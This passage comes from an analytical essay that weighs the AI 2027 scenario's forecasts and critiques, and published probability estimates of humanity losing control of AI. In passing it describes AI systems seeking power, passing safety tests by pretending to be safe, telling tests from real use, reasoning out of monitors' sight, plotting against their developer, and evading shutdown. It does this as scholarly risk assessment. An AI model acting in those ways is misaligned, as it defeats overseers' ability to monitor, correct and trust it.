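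The theft of Agent-2, for example, explains why the American government feels it must not slow down, which makes the race more believable. But a takeoff in 2027 that includes a theft in February is less probable than a takeoff in 2027 with or without a theft. The story also adds a leaked memo in October and a 6–4 vote, and the probability of that exact sequence must be close to zero, as its writers would agree.

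The conclusion need not have a probability close to zero, because OpenBrain could reach a takeoff with no theft and no leak. The conclusion of the first ending does depend on three broader claims: that AI can automate AI research, that progress then accelerates instead of stalling, and that training produces aims that the company did not intend and fails to correct. Since the conclusion needs all three, a supporter needs evidence for each, and a critic should dispute at least one of them. Readers who have just followed each step will find the end more probable than they should, as the earlier five-step story showed.

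### Why write it in such detail?

In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland acknowledged that vague statements are more likely to be true, but said that working through specific hypotheses is also valuable, even if each is unlikely. The group compared their work to the American military's war games about Taiwan. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people, and said that having to describe the whole scenario made them notice questions they would otherwise have missed.

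The AI 2027 team also argued that concrete predictions let people judge years later who was right, and they offered prizes for the best rival scenarios. This defence has held up well, since outsiders found mistakes in the team's models within months, which they could hardly have done with a general warning that AI might soon advance quickly. But it is a better reason to publish the scenario than to believe it. Even when writers open their assumptions to criticism, most readers may remember the biological weapons in the story and forget the uncertainty in the forecasts.

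### How the group arrived at 2027

The timing depends mainly on when a company first builds a "superhuman coder". *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as an AI that does any coding task in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of it as it has research engineers, using 5 per cent of its computing power. The paper estimates the date in two ways.

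The first extends a trend that METR had measured in AI systems' time horizons. A system has an 80 per cent time horizon of one hour if it succeeds 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The best model in March 2025 had a horizon of 15 minutes, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that this horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. They then estimated the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's central estimate was 1.5 months of work and Lifland's was 10 years.

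The second method starts from an estimate of when AI will match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks. It then adds time for what real research requires but the benchmark leaves out, such as handling huge codebases or working without a score to aim at. Lifland estimated that learning to work without a score would add 6 months, with a range from less than one month to 45 months.

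With this method, Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2028 and Jurkovic's was 2027. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch used the same method with their own estimates and got 2032. They endorsed the approach in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, so the difference came from judgements about the size of the gaps. *Comments on AI 2027* objects that people are bad at listing such gaps in advance and keep discovering new ones after AI has closed the old ones. When Lifland allowed for factors outside both models, his median was 2030.

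### titotal's criticism of the curve

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published the most detailed critique of these models. Much of it concerned the possibility that time horizons would grow faster than exponentially, which Lifland gave a 45 per cent chance and Jurkovic 40 per cent. In the model, each doubling would then take 10 per cent less time than the one before. The table compares that curve with steady doubling, leaving out any speedup from AI helping with research.

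| Doublings from 15 minutes | Time horizon reached | Months needed with steady doubling | Months needed if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 22.5 | 18.4 |
| 10 | About 6 working weeks | 45 | 29.3 |
| 20 | About 130 working years | 90 | 39.5 |
| 40 | About 137 million working years | 180 | 44.3 |

The time needed for n doublings in the last column is 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. This total stays below 45 months however large n is, so the time horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028. That date depends only on the first doubling time and the 10 per cent reduction per doubling, not on the starting horizon. A Reddit user replaced the 15-minute starting horizon with 15 nanoseconds, and the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026.

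The accelerating curve also reduces the effect of disagreements that ought to matter. The gap between Jurkovic's requirement of 1.5 months and Lifland's of 10 years makes a difference of more than two years with steady doubling, but only about eight months on the accelerating curve. Titotal concluded that the choice of curve largely determined the forecast, and that its inventors had offered little evidence for it. They had also left uncertainty about the 10 per cent out of their simulations.

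Lifland checked titotal's article for errors before publication and conceded several points. One argument for acceleration had been that companies were releasing models sooner after finishing them. Titotal pointed out that this would make progress look faster than it was, and the forecast now includes a note that the argument was mistaken. Lifland had already revised the models in May after earlier feedback, moving his median from 2027 to 2029 under the first method and from 2028 to 2030 under the second. A later correction fixed a coding error that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research along the way and had shifted the median by about nine months.

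He still defended the model as the least bad one available and argued that publishing it let others see where the estimates came from. Others took positions between his and titotal's. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts much of titotal's case, and its writer had run the code with the chance of the accelerating curve set to about zero. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* objects that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. One commenter replied to Lifland that a bad model can be worse than none, citing the economist Paul Samuelson's forecasts that Soviet output would overtake America's.

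Titotal seems right that the assumptions largely determine the date. In December 2025 the forecasters added a disclaimer that their work relied substantially on intuitive judgement, because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from. The models are useful for showing which judgements lead to which dates, but they add little independent support for those judgements. A reader who doubted that progress would accelerate has no reason to change their mind because of a simulation built on that assumption.

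### The authors grade themselves

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened and estimated that the quantitative measures had advanced at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote it for the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded and which produced the scenario.

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
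|---|---|---|
| Best score at fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65 per cent figure depends on how the graders combined the results. Averaging by category gave between 58 and 66 per cent. Counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84, but 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing, which the graders thought deserved less weight. Time horizons were on schedule relative to the trajectory the original model implied, but a third behind the one in the published graph, which the group had drawn incorrectly.

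AI 2027's prediction of how much AI would speed up research did badly, mostly because its starting estimate was too high. After AI 2027 came out, METR reported a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools from early 2025. The AI Futures Project then lowered its estimate of the speedup in early 2025, and its new estimate for the end of that year was close to its original estimate for the beginning.

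At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing and staff moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Some of the grades have since improved. One of the graders wrote in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of the predictions and valuations were about on track. In its update for the first quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount.

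### What the early predictions can test

The group said that their predictions up to the end of 2026 mostly extend existing trends in computing, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027 the story depends on AI speeding up AI research, which they considered much harder to predict. Someone who expected that speed-up to be small could have made nearly the same predictions for 2025. If fast revenue growth has a probability of 0.8 under one account and 0.7 under its rival, seeing it favours the first by a factor of only 1.14. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to tell with confidence whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

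Claims about AI systems' aims are even harder to grade. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* complained that nobody can score the claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong. The break-in at Hugging Face provides some evidence, because the July agents seem to have resembled the scenario's Agent-3, which is dishonest but doesn't plot against the company. Agent-4 is the first to plot, and nothing from July shows that a more capable model would do so.

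Unwritten reasoning is a better test because AI 2027 gave it a date and it matters later in the story. AI 2027 predicted that it would become worthwhile by April 2027, and said the story would be considerably more hopeful if AI systems kept thinking in readable English. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was already doing some of its reasoning without writing it out. This is a success for the scenario, though monitors can still learn something from what Astra does write.

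### The rival account: AI as a normal technology

Also in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. In their account, after a more capable model is invented, companies still have to build products from it, and people have to reorganise their work around those products. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to keep control of AI by fairly ordinary means, such as monitoring, audits and limits on what a system can access.

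| Observation | If AI 2027 is broadly right | If AI is a normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores keep rising quickly | Expected | Expected |
| Most businesses change slowly | Expected until late in the takeoff | Expected for decades |
| AI makes algorithms improve 10 times as fast | Expected soon after coding is automated | Very surprising |
| Ordinary safeguards hold as agents become more capable | Surprising | Expected |

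Much of the everyday argument between the two camps is about the first two rows, which hardly distinguish them. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms is weak evidence against AI 2027, because its takeoff happens inside one company before most of the economy has changed. High benchmark scores are equally weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor. In November 2025, people from both sides published a joint article agreeing that AI would probably saturate most existing benchmarks soon, and that it would remain a normal technology until much stronger systems existed.

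The third row is the most useful. In the scenario, AI nearly doubles the speed of a company's software research by the end of 2026 and multiplies the speed of algorithmic progress by 10 in June 2027. If a careful measurement in mid-2027 found a factor of 1.5, the scenario's schedule would have failed. A factor of 10 would be very hard to reconcile with the view that AI is a normal technology. With a factor of 3, both sides could probably adjust their accounts to fit. Kokotajlo's group could also keep moving the story to later years, so their published probabilities matter more. Anyone can score those, and they leave some chance that the takeoff doesn't come for decades. At least one sceptic has also made a prediction that could be proved wrong. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027.

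### How well people have forecast AI progress

Sceptical forecasters have often underestimated the speed of AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on other questions) how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave an average of 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute reported that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert in its regular survey is still substantially underestimating progress.

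Other forecasts were too fast, or too fast on some measures and too slow on others. Elon Musk forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* rates as mostly false. In a survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite, forecasters expected a score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81. The same forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenues by about half. A scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 correctly anticipated $100 million training runs and American limits on chip exports, but by the group's own account it also got many things wrong.

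A forecast can also fail because one input is wrong. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI would become transformative, based on how much computing it might need. According to a retrospective by Scott Alexander, she came close on spending and on the price of computing. But she had assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30 per cent a year, and the real figure was nearer 200 per cent. She had said she was least sure of this input.

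It is unclear how far such errors should change anyone's view of a takeoff. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But it points out that someone can expect rapid benchmark progress and still think human-level AI is far off, because they consider benchmarks a poor guide to it. The Forecasting Research Institute's finding therefore weakens the case for long timelines that relied on slow benchmark progress. It does much less to weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's case, which depends on how long it takes to put a capable model to use.

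## Estimates of the chance of losing control of AI

AI 2027 follows one route to catastrophe in detail. Other researchers have tried to estimate how likely people are to lose control of AI by any route of roughly that kind, with answers ranging from well under 1 per cent to more than 75 per cent. No such catastrophe has happened, so nobody can score these estimates the way historians could score predictions about an archive. But a reader can check how each estimate was made and how easily it would change.

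### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote one of the most discussed estimates while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considers AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks such as research or military strategy, make plans, and understand how gaining power would help those plans. To estimate the existential risk they pose by 2070, he split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

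| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that look attractive but would seek power in unintended ways | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
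| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The last column contains two estimates of the chance of losing control of AI. Carlsmith put the chance of a failure costing a trillion dollars at about 14 per cent, and the chance of one from which humanity never recovers at about 5 per cent.

He set the third premise at 40 per cent partly because he expected testing to expose many dangerous systems. A system could pass by pretending to be safe, but he thought only some would have a reason to, and that developers would be watching for it. On the fifth premise, he pointed out that a trillion dollars in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, falls far short of ending human power. He also expected people to react to early failures, much as nuclear accidents led the United States to build fewer reactors. In May 2022 he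 added a note raising his total to more than 10 per cent, but gave no new figures for the premises.

### How far the result moves

If we lower each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points and leave the sixth alone, the product falls to 1.8 per cent. If we raise them by ten points, it becomes 12 per cent, more than six times as high. Yet hardly anyone could say what evidence would justify 50 per cent for the third premise instead of 40. Carlsmith's central estimate also moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood, and his lowest and highest inputs gave about 1 and 40 per cent. A reader who now considers the first two premises certain gets 10 per cent, without having learned anything about whether people can control such systems.

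Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, reached a far higher figure of 77 per cent using a shorter, three-premise version of the argument that Carlsmith had included. Carlsmith gave the premises probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which also multiply to about 5 per cent. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, gave them 85, 95 and 95 per cent.

The two totals differ by a factor of about 17. Whether anyone can build such systems by 2070 accounts for a factor of only 1.3, the difficulty of making them safe for 2.7, and the chance that unsafe ones would then disempower humanity for 4.75. Multiplying the estimates shows where most of the gap comes from, but not who is right. Soares expects that an AI able to design microscopic machines could kill everyone at once. He thinks this ability would arrive suddenly, because a design that is 90 per cent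 finished does not do 90 per cent of the damage. Carlsmith replied that the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and improved gradually. If AI improves in the same way, people will see failures small enough to learn from.

### Does splitting an event bias the answer?

Soares thought even 77 per cent was probably too low, partly because of what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. *The multi-stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) describes Yudkowsky's example. The forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 50 per cent chance of getting through each of the six stages he needed to pass to win the Republican nomination, and so about a 2 per cent chance of winning it. Yudkowsky objected that a candidate who has survived five stages is stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50 per cent. If the chance is 50 per cent at the first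 stage and 80 per cent at each later one, the overall chance is 16 per cent.

Carlsmith avoided the simplest form of this mistake by making each probability conditional on the earlier premises, but that is hard to do fully. To judge the fifth premise, he had to picture a world in which companies had released AI systems that did a trillion dollars of damage, and any earlier warnings had failed to prevent it. People in such a world are probably worse at correcting mistakes than people in the real one.

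Avoiding extreme probabilities also lowers the result. Someone who never goes above 80 per cent for any premise can't get more than 26 per cent from six of them, whatever the evidence. Multiplying the premises' probabilities also leaves out every way the disaster could happen if one of the premises were false. For example, a company might release a dangerous system by accident even though nobody found it attractive to use. Carlsmith suggested adding a percentage point or two for such cases. In a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a forum post about the report, Rob Bensinger objected that a 5 per cent estimate means being 95 per cent confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed to him far too confident.

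Splitting a risk into parts can also make the estimate too high. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's approach, in which several conditions must all hold for disaster to happen, with a later argument by Soares that any one of several conditions would be enough. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that adding up many routes to disaster inflates the total if each estimate is slightly too high. The experts who judged the missile crisis made this error when Tetlock and Lebow asked them about each violent ending separately.

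Using fewer premises doesn't avoid the problem because, as Carlsmith warns, it can be hard to see how many things a short argument requires. The last premise in his three-step version assumes that unsafe systems seek power, that they do so on a large scale and that nobody stops them in time. A reader might find the whole premise plausible and still doubt one of its parts. *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, by Thorstad, questions the first part. It sets out five challenges to several researchers' mathematical arguments that AI systems with a wide variety of goals would seek power. If those arguments failed, there would be one less reason for a high estimate, though this wouldn't show that such systems are safe. If Carlsmith's third premise fell from 40 to 10 per cent as a result, his total would drop to 1.3 per cent, even with the other premises unchanged.

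### Survival also needs a story

Anyone who expects humanity to keep control is also making claims about how events will unfold. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways this could happen:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful systems have goals that leave humanity alone.
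- People reliably detect and disable the systems that do not.

Each story has its own difficulties. A ban has to hold for a very long time even though every country would gain by breaking it. Detection has to keep working as systems improve, and Cappelen and colleagues expect developers to respond to better safeguards by building more dangerous systems. They also note that preventing accidents, which helps with detection, could make a ban less likely, because it may take a serious accident to get one.

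Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so the chance of destruction is the product of their chances of failure, each conditional on the earlier failures. If each story has a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance of destruction is 6.25 per cent. A pessimist who gives each story a 10 per cent chance of success puts it at about 66 per cent, and an optimist who gives each 90 per cent puts it at 1 in 10,000. The optimist's chance of survival, 99.99 per cent, is about three times the pessimist's 34 per cent. The paper says the optimist thinks survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but that is the ratio between their chances of destruction.

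These figures are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's. They cover a few thousand years instead of 50, and they count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to direct their own lives, but not AI systems simply holding political control.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that anyone who isn't very confident in particular survival stories should put the risk at 5 per cent or more. They are right that an optimist should explain how things would go well. But the way they put the question also affects the answer. Someone with no idea about any of the four stories, any one of which is enough for survival, might give each a 50 per cent chance and arrive at a 6 per cent chance of destruction. If the same person, knowing no more, were asked about four things that must all go right for humanity to survive, 50 per cent for each would give a 94 per cent chance of destruction.

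### The case against using these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on any estimate of existential risk from AI. In their view, a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways, none of which works for this risk.

One way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, and a different choice of records might change the answer by 20 per cent. Nobody has comparable records of superintelligent AI. Another way is to calculate from a theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how size relates to frequency, so they can estimate the risk of an impact larger than any they have seen. No theory of that quality connects progress in AI with loss of control.

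The third approach is to trust a forecaster's judgement because of a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that success in predicting elections is little evidence of skill in predicting extinction, and that ordinary scoring barely penalises people who overestimate the probability of rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. With squared-error scoring, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the first forecaster would have the better score.

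That number is so large because the two are forecasting different events, most of which are not rare. A test that used only rare events would need far fewer questions. If someone gives each of 300 independent events a 1 per cent chance and none of them happens, the forecasts look too high, because correct forecasts would have only a 5 per cent chance of that result. The harder problem is to find 300 questions that resemble the loss of control of AI and will have answers within a few years.

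Narayanan and Kapoor also think the published figures are probably too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Carlsmith acknowledges that most of the people he talks to about these questions share his concern. This is a good reason to discount agreement among such people, though we can't tell from it by how much.

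### Attempts to find a reference class

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected dozens of possible precedents for superhuman AI and worked out what each would imply. His estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which class of precedents he used and how he averaged them. The table shows his weighted averages for four of the classes over 50 years.

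| Reference class | What he measured | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A new species far more intelligent than the rest | Share of other species that die out | 6.7% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction | 3.9% |
| Product defects | Share of products with a serious defect | 2.3% |
| Known threats such as asteroids and bioterrorism | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% |

The highest average comes partly from the large mammals that disappeared after humans arrived, so this class carries one disputed narrative into another.

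No invention has wiped out humanity, so a simple count of past inventions would give a risk of zero. Freitas-Groff used a standard statistical correction that estimates the risk as 0.5/(n + 1) when none of n inventions has caused such a disaster. If seven inventions seemed threatening, the risk is 6 per cent, and if 81 did, it is 0.6 per cent. Another common correction, 1/(n + 2), gives 11 per cent for the list of seven. The estimate therefore depends mostly on which inventions are listed and which correction is used. It is also subject to the selection effect that weakens the record of nuclear peace as evidence.

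Freitas-Groff acknowledges the objection that each side will pick the reference class it likes, but answers that it still helps to see which class a conclusion requires. That seems right, since someone who puts the risk at one in a hundred thousand has to explain why AI is more like an asteroid than a new species. But his averages are not a measured base rate, because they depend on weights he chose himself, and he describes the work as rough.

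### Is AI too different for precedent?

People who worry about AI often argue that it is different because no earlier invention could make plans of its own. In a 2026 online debate, critics objected that no evidence could count against this argument. They said a believer can answer any obstacle by saying that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way round it, and can dismiss the reassuring behaviour of today's systems because the claim concerns later ones. The critics added that historians with full archives still disagree about what caused past events, so predictions from abstract argument should be even less reliable.

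Others answered that history is a good guide to how quickly businesses adopt a technology but a poor guide to what the technology can do. Electricity did not replace most mental work, but there was never an obvious way for it to do so, as there is for AI. They also saw no real alternative to abstract argument about whether AI could disempower humanity.

The two sides seem to be talking about different claims. One is that AI is different because it can do AI research. Earlier inventions lacked this ability, and the claim has consequences that people can measure now, such as how much each new model speeds up research, so it is a reason to set a precedent aside. The other claim is that a sufficiently intelligent system would overcome any obstacle. It has no measurable consequences until such a system exists, so people who rely on it protect their conclusion from evidence, much as Popper feared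 biologists could protect the claim that every trait is an adaptation.

Academic writing on the subject includes plenty of the second kind. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of tipping points. Some of the papers tie the danger to machines becoming conscious, and one predicts that AI will develop motives as it becomes aware of its own mortality. Bareis and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove or disprove these futures, only judge how plausible they are. This is too sweeping for an argument like Carlsmith's, because researchers can already test whether training removes unwanted power-seeking from existing systems. The results are evidence about his third premise, though they do not settle it.

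### What forecasting panels found

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament lasting several months in which AI experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They exchanged arguments and could earn money for persuading one another. Narayanan and Kapoor report the results.

| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the group gave less than | 0.25% | Close to 0% |
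| Median | 3% | 0.38% |
| A quarter of the group gave more than | 12% | 1% |

The medians differ by a factor of eight, and the institute reported that few people changed their minds. In a follow-up published in 2024, it chose 22 people who disagreed strongly and asked them to find out why. The concerned group's final median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent.

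The follow-up also looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. Much of their dispute was about how soon things could go badly wrong, since they were much nearer to agreement about the next thousand years. Over that period, the sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being.

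Superforecasters have the better general record, which is a reason to prefer their figure. But they underestimated AI progress even more than the experts did, as in their forecasts about the mathematical olympiad. In 2025 the institute checked whether participants' accuracy on settled questions was related to their views on long-term risk. It found no clear link, so we can't yet tell from accuracy which group to trust about extinction.

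The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says opinions vary widely on how likely a loss of control is. It judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for one but were improving in relevant areas, such as working independently. It also warned that models had become better at telling a test from real use, which makes reassuring test results harder to trust. The report came out in February, five months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

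### Deciding without a reliable number

A government that rejects every estimate still has to decide what to do. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would cut the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by a tenth. On a simple comparison of costs, it is worth having if the chance without it is above 1 per cent. Officials who turn it down are acting as if the chance were lower, or as if the precaution would not work. As Carlsmith says, we often bet on the future through our actions, even if we make no explicit forecast.

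Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help on balance even if the risk were negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development. Their argument is partly political. They say a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and a guess is not enough. Someone could agree with this argument and still think the danger is large.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either, and that a good policy should also work if the risk is high. This is a fair criticism, especially since Narayanan and Kapoor say restrictions would probably make an existential catastrophe more likely. That is also a forecast about an event with no precedent, and it needs the same kind of support they demand from others.

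Another reader pointed out that a single probability of disaster is not what a policymaker most needs. In the example above, the decision depends as much on the claim that the precaution removes a tenth of the risk as on the risk itself. With asteroids, we can estimate the danger if nobody acts and then how much a deflection mission would reduce it. AI has no clear equivalent of nobody acting, because companies already work to make their systems do what customers want. Cappelen and colleagues likewise suggest that the chance of disaster given a particular safety strategy may be more useful than the overall chance. Comparing two strategies this way requires a separate story about the future for each.
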